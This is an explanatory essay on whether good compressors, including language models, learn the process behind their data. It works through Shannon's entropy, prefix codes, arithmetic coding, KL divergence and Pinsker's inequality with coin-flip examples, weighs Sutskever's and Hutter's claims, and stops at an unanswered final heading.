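# Do optimal compressors learn the process that generated their data? Shannon's information theory, Solomonoff induction and what they prove

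## What does it mean to say that a good compressor learns what generated its data?

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits so that a second program, the decompressor, can restore the original exactly. It works only when the data have some regularity, so a page of English shrinks well but a file of random bits does not shrink at all. Many people in machine learning conclude that a program that compresses some body of data well enough must have learned the process that produced the data. They now say this mostly about language models, programs trained to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") of a text. The argument applies to these models because a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, and vice versa.

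The claim is based on two mathematical theories, Claude Shannon's from 1948 and Ray Solomonoff's from the early 1960s. Whether they support it depends a good deal on what "learned the process" means.

### Strings, sources and models

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, such as letters, bits, or H and T for coin flips. A source is whatever produces the string. A probability distribution μ describes the source by giving every string a probability, and the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time and each flip is independent of the others, the string HHT has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the probabilities of the eight possible strings of three flips add up to one.

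Dividing one such probability by another gives the conditional probability of the next symbol, meaning its probability given everything before it. After HH, the probability of a third head is μ(HHH)/μ(HH) = 0.343/0.49 = 0.7. For the coin, the probability of heads is 0.7 whatever came before. In English, the next letter depends heavily on the earlier ones, and after a "q" the letter "u" is nearly certain.

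A predictor or compressor rarely has access to the true distribution μ. It uses its own distribution, called a model, in place of μ, and a compressor assigns shorter codes to strings that are more likely under the model.

This way of treating a source goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon described a source as producing symbols one after another, with probabilities that may depend on the earlier symbols. His examples included English, German, Chinese, digitised speech and toy languages of five letters. His definition covers both physical systems and mathematical models of them, and he set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He took the source's probabilities as given and asked how short, on average, a code for its messages can be.

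Solomonoff, an American mathematician, asked how to predict what comes next in a sequence, assuming only that its source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate the source's probabilities. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he describes the problem as extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols, and he thought almost every problem of induction could be put in this form. He circulated a preliminary report in 1960 and published the full paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, in two parts in March and June 1964 (History of Information, *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*). In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for the theory as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general.

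### Who makes the claim

Its best-known advocate is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist in 2023. In March of that year, he told NVIDIA's Jensen Huang that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", in the wording of NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). According to a full transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argued that to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, the network has to learn what lies behind them, including people's hopes, motives and situations, even though training may look like learning only the correlations. He described text as a projection of the world and said that more accurate prediction recovers the world at a higher resolution.

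Sutskever put it more strongly in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (27 March 2023). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that a system trained to imitate people might never surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. In this strong form, the claim is that past some level of accuracy, prediction requires understanding the causes behind the data. R&D World quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressing a related view, that people understand language in much the same way as large language models do.

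Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who wrote the treatise with Rathmanner, had launched a cash prize for compression much earlier. His stated motive was a related idea, that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. The contest's list of questions and answers, the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, makes the stronger claim, "Lossless compression implies AI". KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) announced €50,000 for compressing a 100 MB extract of Wikipedia below the record of 18 MB. The contest now uses a 1 GB extract and offers a nominal €500,000. The latest record on the contest's own page, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, dates from September 2024, when Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the file to 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per byte of text. That figure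 includes the decompressor, since a contestant could otherwise hide the whole text inside it.

Sutskever and Hutter both argue by example. Sutskever asks his listener to imagine a detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word. Hutter blanks out twelve words of a Wikipedia passage about markup languages. Someone who knows no English can only guess from repeated patterns. A reader who knows English can fill in several more blanks, including "two", which requires the concept of counting, and an expert on markup can fill in nearly all the rest.

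These examples show that knowledge of the subject helps with prediction. The claim depends on the converse, that good prediction requires such knowledge, which is harder to establish. A program might name the criminal because it has kept track of the clues, but it might also have memorized the novel in training or learned that the culprit is rarely the first suspect. Sutskever's argument is strongest for a large number of unfamiliar novels, where memorized endings are useless and crude rules of thumb soon stop improving the score. Even then, the program might produce the right names without representing the plot. Hutter responds with something close to a definition: a program that restores missing words as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding.

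Sutskever did mention one piece of evidence from inside a network. OpenAI had trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that, once the network predicted well enough, one of its units corresponded to the review's sentiment. This finding bears on the strong claim more directly than any compression score can, though it concerns one feature in one network.

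### The weak form

In August 2023, Sutskever tried to give the idea a mathematical basis in "An observation on Generalization", a talk at a Simons Institute workshop in Berkeley (Nuit Blanche, 2023). He wanted to explain why unsupervised learning helps with other tasks, such as why training a model only to predict the next pixel of unlabelled images should help it recognise what is in a picture.

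His answer, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, starts from two files, X and Y. Join them and compress the result. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint archive is smaller than the two separate archives together, and the saving measures the structure that the files share. If both files record flips of the same bent coin, for example, a compressor that has estimated the 70% from X can reuse it for Y. The ideal compressor replaces a file with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of this program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network is a search through small programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

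He claimed that the ideal compressor has low regret, meaning that no other method could have drawn much more help from X in predicting Y. This claim is about prediction, not about the process that generated the files. About that process, he said only that when a simple function turns one file into the other, a good compressor might "maybe even internally try to recover this function". He also granted that every unsupervised method fails on uniformly random files, because they contain nothing to learn.

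He made a larger concession about the GPT models, saying that their behaviour can be explained without any of this theory because "it's just the conditional distribution of text on the internet". A document with a repeating pattern will probably keep repeating it, so a model with the right conditional probabilities will continue the pattern too. This is the weak form of the claim, that the compressor has the right probabilities. It implies nothing about how the compressor or the source arrives at them.

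Sutskever turned to images for a more direct test. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a network called iGPT to predict pixels one after another, and the better it predicted, the more accurately a simple classifier could identify the category of the pictured object from the network's internal activity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Sutskever took this as support for the view that such training goes beyond modelling the distribution of the data. The support is weaker than it sounds, because pictures of dogs and pictures of lorries continue differently, so a network that only modelled the distribution very well would also have reason to distinguish them. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever discussed why people generalize better than models, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the models had already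 learned the reality behind the text.

### Four things a compressor could recover

There are intermediate positions between having the right probabilities and having the process itself. It helps to set them out as a ladder, in which each rung asks for more than the one below:

1. **Next-symbol probabilities.** For the coin: the next flip is heads with probability 0.7.
2. **The distribution over the whole future.** Ten heads in a row have probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and every other event, however remote, also gets its true probability.
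3. **A program or formula for the distribution.** "Flips are independent, and each is heads with probability 0.7", as an explicit rule from which anyone can calculate the rest.
4. **The mechanism.** A bent piece of metal, and the way it turns in the air.

A predictor with exactly the right next-symbol probabilities after every possible past would also give the right probability to every longer continuation, because the probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. Real predictors are only approximately right, and an error that is negligible for the next symbol can become large over a long stretch. For example, a predictor that only counts will, after h heads in n flips, give heads the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Solomonoff also derived when he applied his 1964 theory to sequences of this kind. If a coin has a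 true bias of 0.7 and lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips, the rule gives 701/1,002, or 0.6996, which is almost exactly right for the next flip. Over the next million flips, the share of heads will fall between 69.9% and 70.1% with a probability of about 97%. The counting predictor puts that probability at between 5% and 6%, because its forecast still allows for a true bias of 0.68 or 0.72.

A predictor can give the correct probability to every future event without identifying the rule that generates the data. Suppose the source follows one of two rules, and the predictor starts by giving them equal weight. Under the first rule, every flip is heads with probability 0.7. Under the second, the first flip is fair and every later flip is heads with probability 0.7. If the first flip comes up heads, the weights shift to about 58% and 42% and stay there, because the two rules agree on all later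 flips. From the second flip on, the predictor's probabilities are correct, but no amount of further data can determine which rule the source follows. This is a failure only if the goal is to identify the rule, since the forecasts are unaffected.

Even when we know the formula, more data of the same sort cannot tell us which mechanism produced it. An urn with seven red balls and three white ones, from which someone draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back, yields the same distribution as the coin if "red" stands for heads. So does a computer that picks a random digit and prints H for 0 to 6. Any compressor will do equally well, on average, on all three. Shannon relied on this kind of equivalence when he made imitation English in which each letter depends on the one before. He opened a book at random, picked a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter occurred, and copied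 the letter after it. He found this simpler than using a table of letter pairs and a book of random numbers. He called the methods equivalent, which is true of their output.

Compressing a deterministic string well also doesn't show which process generated it. The Hutter Prize page gives the example of a thousand digits that look random until one recognises them as digits of π, after which a short program can both compress them and predict the next. But many different formulas produce π, and the digits do not show which one generated the string. Similarly, Kepler's laws compress Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into a few lines without mentioning gravity, which keeps the planets in their orbits.

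On this ladder, "the conditional distribution of text on the internet" belongs on the first rung, or on the second if the probabilities are right after every possible prompt. The shortest program described in the Simons talk may belong on the third. "The process that produced the text" belongs on the fourth, although the words "some representation of" allow for a partial recovery. For example, a network might capture a reviewer's sentiment but little else about how people come to write reviews.

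## Why are compression and prediction the same task?

A compressor can be used as a predictor, and vice versa, because code lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. A string with probability P should get a code of −log₂ P bits, which is the number of times one has to halve 1 to reach P. For example, a string with probability 1/8 should get a 3-bit code. Conversely, giving a string an L-bit code amounts to giving it a probability of 2^(−L).

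### Prefix codes and Kraft's inequality

One of Shannon's examples in 1948 was a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. He encoded A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. The string ABAD then becomes 0100111, which is seven bits, one fewer than with two bits per letter. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder reading from left to right can decode each letter as soon as its codeword is complete, without commas between them. A code with this property is called a prefix code.

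Without this property, decoding can fail. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, gives the example of a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 01. Each codeword is different, but 010 could mean either ab or ca. Some codes avoid this ambiguity without being prefix codes, but Grünwald points out that for each of them there is a prefix code with the same codeword lengths. Since only the lengths matter here, we can consider prefix codes alone.

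Short codewords are scarce. If 0 is a codeword, every other codeword has to begin with 1, so that single choice uses up half of the possibilities. A codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^(−L), and Kraft's inequality states that the shares cannot add up to more than one:

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + 2^(−L₃) + … ≤ 1

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, represents each codeword as an interval on the line from 0 to 1. The codeword 10 stands for all the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.10, which run from 1/2 up to 3/4. A codeword of L bits covers an interval of length 2^(−L). Two intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other. This never happens in a prefix code, so its intervals are all separate. They fit on a line of length 1, which proves that their lengths add up to at most 1.

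Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. We can construct one by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each length L in turn, cutting an interval of length 2^(−L) from the left end of the remaining line. Every earlier interval is a whole multiple of the current one in length, so the current one starts at a multiple of its own length. It is therefore a binary interval, and its codeword is the first L binary digits of its starting point. For the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the intervals start at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which gives Shannon's code again: 0, 10, 110 and 111. No prefix code has lengths 1, 1 and 2, because their intervals would add up to 1.25.

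Kraft's inequality makes code lengths and probabilities interchangeable. If a prefix code gives a string a codeword of L bits, we can assign that string the number 2^(−L). These numbers behave like probabilities, except that they may sum to less than one if the code leaves some codewords unused. To go from a probability distribution P to a code, we round each −log₂ P up to a whole number of bits, L. Rounding up makes 2^(−L) no larger than P, so the sum is still at most one, and a prefix code with those lengths exists.

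The inequality also explains why most files do not shrink. In any prefix code, an n-bit string whose code is more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself uses more than 2^(−(n−20)) of the total the inequality allows. There can therefore be fewer than 2^(n−20) such strings, which is less than one in a million of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Like a probability distribution, a code can favour some strings only at the expense of others.

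### Entropy and the limit on compression

The best average length depends on the source. For Shannon's four letters, the code above uses 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter on average. The entropy of a source is the average of −log₂ P over its possible outcomes:

H = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x))

For the four letters, H is also 1.75, because every probability is a power of 1/2 and the code lengths need no rounding. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The 70% coin has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.881 bits.

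By the source coding theorem, no prefix code can have an average length below H, and some prefix code always has an average length below H + 1. The upper limit holds because rounding adds less than one bit to each codeword. For the lower limit, Shannon argued that a lossless encoder must pass on all the source's entropy, and that a binary digit can carry at most one bit of it.

One bit of slack is a lot for a single coin flip. A code that handles flips one at a time needs at least one bit for each, so it can't compress the 70% coin. Coding pairs of flips works better. Heads twice has probability 0.49, the two mixed pairs have 0.21 each, and tails twice has 0.09. With codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, a pair takes 1.81 bits on average, or 0.905 bits per flip. In general, if a code treats each block of N symbols as one message, the slack is at most 1 bit per block, or 1/N bits per symbol.

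Shannon also showed why long strings are hard to compress below the entropy. If a source has entropy H per symbol, a long string of N symbols from it will almost certainly be one whose probability is roughly 2^(−HN), and there are roughly 2^(HN) such strings. A thousand flips of the 70% coin can come out in 2^1000 ways, but nearly all of the probability is spread over about 2^881 of them, and telling those apart takes about 881 bits.

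Prediction enters Shannon's theory when symbols depend on earlier ones, as they do in English. The entropy of a block of N symbols, divided by N, limits how far a code can compress such blocks. Someone who has seen the earlier symbols in a block still has some average uncertainty about the next one. Shannon proved that the block's entropy per symbol is exactly the mean of these uncertainties, from the first symbol to the Nth. So the harder the symbols are to predict on average, the less such blocks can be compressed.

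Shannon used prediction to measure how much of written English is determined by the structure of the language. In one method, he deleted letters from a passage and asked someone to restore them. If the person could do so with half of the letters missing, the structure of the language must determine at least half of the text. This and two other methods all gave about 50%, ignoring structure that spans more than about eight letters.

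### Log loss is code length

These results concern averages over a source, but for a predictor the same identity holds for each individual string, wherever the string came from.

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that actually occurred. If a predictor gives heads 70%, it loses 0.515 bits when heads comes up and 1.737 bits when tails does. On the string HHTH, its total loss is 0.515 + 0.515 + 1.737 + 0.515, or about 3.281 bits. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1029, and −log₂ 0.1029 is also 3.281. The two must agree, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, the general statement reads

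−log₂ μ(x₁) − log₂ μ(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ μ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = −log₂ μ(x₁…xₙ)

where μ can be any model that gives the string a positive probability. The left side is the total log loss of the predictor, and the right side is the length of the string's code before rounding.

In the equivalence, "prediction" therefore means giving probabilities and being scored by log loss, rather than guessing the next symbol and counting mistakes. Suppose a second predictor gives heads 99% on every flip. On HHTH, both predictors would guess heads four times and be wrong once. But the second predictor loses 0.0145 bits on each head and 6.64 bits on the tail, for a total of 6.69 bits, about twice the first predictor's loss. If it had given tails a probability of zero, its loss would have been infinite, and the corresponding code would have had no codeword for the string.

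Developers train language models to reduce exactly this loss on a large body of text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard training objective is therefore the same as finding the model that would compress the text into the fewest bits, not counting the bits needed to store the model itself.

### Arithmetic coding

Compressing a file requires actual codewords, not just their lengths. Shannon's proof included a way to construct them, but it starts by sorting all possible messages of a given length by probability. For 100 coin flips, the list would have 2^100 entries. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, avoids the list. At each step, it needs only the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol.

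The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities. For the 70% coin, heads gets the left 70% and tails gets the right 30%. The encoder keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same proportions, and continues to the end of the string. For HHTH, the steps are:

| Flip | Dividing point | Interval kept | Width | Log loss so far |
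|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| H | 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.029 |
| T | 0.343 | 0.343 to 0.49 | 0.147 | 2.766 |
| H | 0.4459 | 0.343 to 0.4459 | 0.1029 | 3.281 |

The width of the last interval is the probability of the whole string. The encoder then picks the shortest codeword whose own interval lies entirely inside this one. No three-bit codeword fits, because 010 covers 0.25 to 0.375, which starts too early, and 011 covers 0.375 to 0.5, which runs past 0.4459. The four-bit codeword 0110 covers 0.375 to 0.4375, which does fit, so HHTH is encoded as 0110.

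The decoder has the same predictor and reverses the steps. The bits 0110 stand for the number 0.375, or a slightly larger number if more bits follow. This is below 0.7, so the first flip was heads. It is also below 0.49, so the second was heads. It is above 0.343, so the third was tails, and below 0.4459, so the fourth was heads. The decoder must also be told that there were four flips, unless the code includes a symbol that marks the end.

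Encoding four flips in four bits saves nothing. The ideal length was 3.281 bits, and rounding added the rest. But the encoder rounds only once, at the end, so the excess does not grow with the string. An interval of width p always contains the interval of some codeword of ⌈−log₂ p⌉ + 1 bits, where the brackets mean rounding up, because a codeword of that length covers an interval at most p/2 wide. The encoded string is therefore always less than two bits longer than the log loss. For a thousand flips of the coin, the log loss averages about 881 bits and rounding adds at most two, while a plain record of heads and tails takes 1,000 bits. Computers' limited precision adds a little more, but Delétang and colleagues note that the addition is negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

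The probabilities may change from one step to the next. Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip and then updates it by counting. It gives the four symbols of HHTH probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, which multiply to 1/20, or 4.32 bits. That is about one bit more than the predictor that was given the bias from the start. The decoder can compute the same probabilities because it has already decoded all the earlier flips by the time it needs the next one. A language model works as a compressor in the same way, with tokens in place of flips. Sender and receiver need identical copies of the network, and the copies must compute identical probabilities, since a small discrepancy at a dividing point could make the decoder choose the wrong token and fail to recover the rest of the text.

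### Turning a compressor into a predictor

The reverse direction starts from code lengths. Let L(x) be the length of a compressor's output for the string x, and let L(xa) be the length for the same string with the symbol a added. Delétang and colleagues give the formula

P(a | x) = 2^(L(x) − L(xa))

The fewer bits a symbol adds to the code, the more probable it was. With ideal code lengths, the formula recovers the predictor's probabilities exactly. In the table above, HHT takes 2.766 bits and HHTH takes 3.281. The difference is 0.515 bits, and 2^(−0.515) is 0.7, the probability the predictor gave the final H.

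Real files have whole numbers of bits, however, and rounding matters more here than it did in the other direction. The arithmetic coder needs 4 bits for HHT, 4 for HHTH and 6 for HHTT. The formula then gives heads a probability of 1 and tails a probability of 1/4, which add up to more than one. Dividing both by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2. Rounding was harmless when the encoder did it once for a whole string, but now we are predicting a single symbol, and the rounding error can be larger than the difference that symbol makes to the file's length.

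An everyday program such as gzip is coarser still, because it writes whole bytes. Adding one character to a file usually leaves the size of the gzip archive unchanged or increases it by one byte (8 bits). By the formula, all characters that add no byte are equally probable, and each is 256 times as probable as a character that adds one.

Ratsaby (2010), in *Prediction by Compression*, had a similar problem with another compressor, the PPMd method in the program 7zip. The first test source produced 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, regardless of what had come before. The best strategy is to guess 0 every time, which is wrong 30% of the time. Ratsaby compressed the recent history together with each possible continuation and favoured the one that gave the shortest file. The error rate was well above 30% at every setting tried. It was still around 40% after Ratsaby changed the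 source and how the data was written out.

This happened because the two candidates for the next bit usually produced files of the same length, so the program had to guess at random. 7zip has a minimum file size, and adding one symbol was usually not enough to change the length. When Ratsaby repeated each candidate 2,000 times before compressing, the lengths differed, and the error rate fell towards 30% as the compressor took longer stretches of the past into account. PPMd estimates the probability of each next symbol and passes it to an arithmetic coder, so it was making predictions even when file size was too coarse a measure to reveal them.

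Gzip poses a further difficulty that finer measurement would not remove. It saves space mainly by replacing a repeated phrase with a short reference to an earlier occurrence. Delétang and colleagues observe that the saving may only appear once the whole phrase is present, whereas the formula adds one byte at a time. To get the next-symbol probabilities that a compressor's lengths imply, we would have to add up 2^(−L) over all the long continuations that begin with each symbol and compare the totals. This is rarely practical, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

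"Language Modeling Is Compression" also tries the one-byte method on photographs. It gives gzip and Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, the first 250 pixels of each 500-pixel row and uses each to generate the rest one at a time. The rows from gzip were much noisier. Chinchilla's continuations were more plausible at first but got worse further along the row as errors built up. Chinchilla was trained to predict one token at a time, so it did not have gzip's problem with phrases. Even for a model of this kind, according to the paper, theory gives no strong guarantee that good compression will lead to good samples.

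### Bad models and convenient codes

Prediction and compression are equivalent even when the model is wrong. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that gives heads 30% loses 5.73 bits on HHTH. Arithmetic coding still turns that predictor into a working compressor, which restores every string perfectly but makes most strings from this coin longer. The equivalence is exact for this model, for the correct one and for a language model, so only the number of bits a language model uses, and not the fact that it is a compressor, could be evidence that it has learned anything about its source.

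On a single string, a wrong model can need fewer bits than the true one. A predictor that gives heads 75% loses 3.25 bits on HHTH, slightly less than the 3.28 bits of the predictor with the true bias of 70%, because three quarters of these flips were heads. In the extreme case, Grünwald notes, someone who designs a code after seeing the data can represent the observed string, whatever it is, by the single bit 1. The true distribution has the shortest code only on average over the strings that the source produces, and the average excess of any other model is its KL divergence from the true distribution.

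A string is therefore simple or complex only relative to a code. Shannon's example was the digits of π. A thousand of them take about 3,322 bits to send if an engineer treats them as random, with all ten digits equally likely, but nothing needs to be sent if the receiver has a machine that is already calculating π. Choosing a code means choosing which strings to expect. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to treat a measure of complexity as a prior, a set of probabilities held before any data arrive.

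Minimum description length is the method of choosing whichever model allows the shortest description of the data. Its critics object that anyone can make a complex thing simple by changing the code. Grünwald answers that the refined form of the method prescribes a particular code for each set of candidate models, and that this code doesn't depend on how the models are written down. This prevents the trick of renaming a string "1", but someone still has to choose the set of candidates. Sterkenburg makes a related objection to the idea that good predictors succeed because they favour simplicity. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so even the predictor that has the coin backwards favours strings that are simple by its own measure. To explain why a predictor does well, one has to say which measure it uses and why the source should produce strings that are simple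 by that measure.

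## How close to the true distribution is a nearly optimal compressor?

If a compressor's output is almost as short as possible on average, its probabilities must be almost right, at least for strings its source often produces. This result is the strongest support in Shannon's theory for the claim that good compressors learn their sources. It follows from calculating how much a wrong model lengthens the output on average.

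### The cost of a wrong model

Suppose a source produces each string x with probability P(x), and a compressor uses a code built for another distribution, Q. Ignoring rounding, the compressor spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on x. The average over the source's strings is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/Q(x))

This is the average log loss, which developers train language models to reduce. Since 1/Q(x) is the same as 1/P(x) times P(x)/Q(x), the logarithm splits into two parts:

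H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The expected code length is the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence of Q from P, written D(P‖Q). No choice of code can change the entropy.

If a compressor assigns heads a probability of 60% for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it uses 0.737 bits for each head and 1.322 for each tail. Its average is 0.7 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.322, or about 0.912 bits per flip, which is 0.031 bits above the entropy of 0.881. Compared with a compressor that uses the true probabilities, it uses 0.415 fewer bits on each tail but 0.222 more on each head, and heads are common enough that the extra bits outweigh the savings.

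Gibbs' inequality states that the losses always outweigh the savings unless the model is exactly right. The proof needs one fact about the natural logarithm: ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Put Q(x)/P(x) in place of t, for every x that the source can produce, and average:

Σ P(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) = Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x) ≤ 0

The left side is minus the KL divergence in nats (natural-logarithm units; one bit is 0.693 nats), so the KL divergence can't be negative. It is zero only if Q(x) = P(x) for every string the source can produce, in which case Q assigns no probability to any other string.

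The last step requires only that the model's probabilities add up to at most one, which Kraft's inequality ensures for any prefix code. *A Short Course in Universal Coding* (Dębowski, 2024) uses this argument to derive the lower limit in the source coding theorem from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. A compressor that reaches the entropy exactly must assign the true probabilities, however it computes them.

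### From excess bits to errors in probability

Real compressors come near the minimum at best. Pinsker's inequality limits how wrong their probabilities can then be. It concerns the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event, known as the total variation distance:

largest error ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2), with D in nats

For the coin, the compressor wastes 0.031 bits per flip, or 0.0216 nats, and the square root of half of 0.0216 is 0.104. Someone who knew only how much it wasted could conclude that its probability of heads was off by at most 0.104, and the true error is 0.1.

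For a coin, the proof is short. As the model's bias q moves away from the true bias p, the KL divergence in nats grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, this rate is at least 4|q − p|. Integrating from p to q gives a KL divergence of at least 2(q − p)², which is Pinsker's inequality rearranged. The bound came so close here because q(1 − q) stays near 1/4, between 0.21 and 0.24, as q moves from 0.7 to 0.6.

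The proof for coins also covers more than two outcomes if we put those to which P gives more probability than Q into one group and the rest into another. The error on the first group is the largest error on any event, and merging outcomes can't increase the KL divergence. According to Sason's *On f-Divergences* (2018), the constant in the inequality is the best possible.

Because of the square root, the guarantee tightens slowly. An excess of 0.01 bits allows an error of 0.059, and dividing the excess by 100 divides the allowed error by only 10. There is no such guarantee in the other direction, because a small error can produce a large excess. If something happens 1% of the time and the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion, the error is only 0.01, but the excess is about 0.22 bits per symbol.

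### Rare contexts and long futures

For a sequence, we can calculate the excess one symbol at a time, since log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), like log loss, is a sum with one term for each step. Averaging over the source's strings gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

total excess = sum over all steps and all pasts of (probability of that past) × (KL divergence for the next symbol after it)

The average excess code length per symbol weights each context, meaning the symbols so far, by how often the source produces it. By Pinsker's inequality, a compressor with a small excess per symbol therefore has a small error in its next-symbol probabilities when averaged with the same weights, though the error can still be large in rare contexts.

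The average can hide a gross error. Suppose a certain phrase comes up once in a million symbols, and one particular letter follows it 99% of the time. A model that is right everywhere else gives that letter 1% and the only alternative 99%. Its excess after the phrase is

0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits

But this adds only 0.0000065 bits to the average per symbol. In a text of a billion characters, the phrase would occur about a thousand times, and the mistake would add about 810 bytes to the compressed file. The record file for the Hutter Prize, which comes from a text of that size, is about 111 million bytes, so the mistake would lengthen it by less than a thousandth of one percent. The error would barely change compression scores, even if the phrase were the dosage instruction for an uncommon drug, but it would be obvious in a test that used only passages with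 this phrase.

A small excess limits how much of the text such errors can affect. If the overall excess is 0.01 bits per symbol, errors that add 6.5 bits per affected symbol can affect at most 0.15% of symbols, though we can't tell from the excess which symbols those are. For any group of contexts chosen in advance, the excess per symbol within the group is at most the overall excess divided by the group's share of the text. With an overall excess of 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality therefore gives no useful limit on how far the predictions are from the true probabilities in a group that makes up less than about one symbol in 290.

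If the source never produces a context, code length doesn't constrain what the model predicts there. For example, a source that always alternates, HTHTHT and so on, never produces HH. One predictor might give heads a probability of 99% after HH and another 1%, but if both predict the alternation perfectly, both have an excess of zero. This doesn't contradict Gibbs' inequality, because both give the string HH a probability of zero, as the source does. They differ only in what they would predict if they were given HH anyway, as when a user gives a language model a prompt that no writer would have written. More data from the same source would not show which predictor was better.

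Small errors also add up over long strings, as they did for the predictor that used Laplace's rule. The coin model with 60% heads wastes 0.031 bits per flip. After 93 flips it has wasted 2 nats, and Pinsker's bound on the error for whole strings reaches 1, the largest error possible, so it no longer rules anything out. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead. Its bound always stays below 1, but after 1,000 flips it is within a billionth of 1.

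The error is that large because, in 1,000 flips, the true coin lands heads more than 650 times with probability above 99.9%, while the model gives this event a probability below 0.1%. The second rung, the right probabilities for the whole future, requires a small total excess over that whole future, not just a small excess per symbol.

### Can another code do better on a single string?

These results concern averages, but people usually have one file to compress. On a single string, a wrong model can need fewer bits than the true one, as the predictor with 75% heads did on HHTH. Large savings are very unlikely, though, if the code is fixed before the source produces the string. The chance that it saves at least k bits over the ideal code for the true distribution is then at most 2^(−k).

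This is because Q(x) is at least 2^k times P(x) on every string where the rival code saves k bits or more. The total probability of these strings under P is therefore at most 2^(−k) times their total under Q, which can't exceed one. Dębowski calls this bound Barron's inequality, after Andrew Barron, who first stated it formally in his doctoral thesis, although information theorists already knew it as folklore.

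The probability that a rival code saves at least 10 bits over the code based on the true distribution is at most 1 in 1,024, and for 20 bits it is less than one in a million. These bounds don't depend on the length of the string, so even on a gigabyte of text a rival code is unlikely to save more than a handful of bits. But the bounds no longer hold if the choice of rival code depends on the string.

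The inequality can be used to test a claim that some distribution is the true distribution of a source. If a rival code fixed in advance compresses the data into 30 fewer bits than a code based on that distribution, then either the claim is false or an event with probability below one in a billion has occurred.

Long strings also let us compare two wrong models. Grünwald imagines two people who encode the same data with different codes, neither of them knowing the true distribution. If the flips are independent, or the source is statistically stable in a more general sense, the code with the shorter expected length will almost certainly compress a long enough string better. For 1,000 flips of the 70% coin, a model with 60% heads needs about 912 bits on average and a model with 50% needs exactly 1,000. Both lengths include the source's entropy, so the 88-bit difference comes entirely from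 KL divergence. We can therefore tell which model is closer to the source in KL divergence, but not how close either of them is.

### How could anyone know that a compressor is near the limit?

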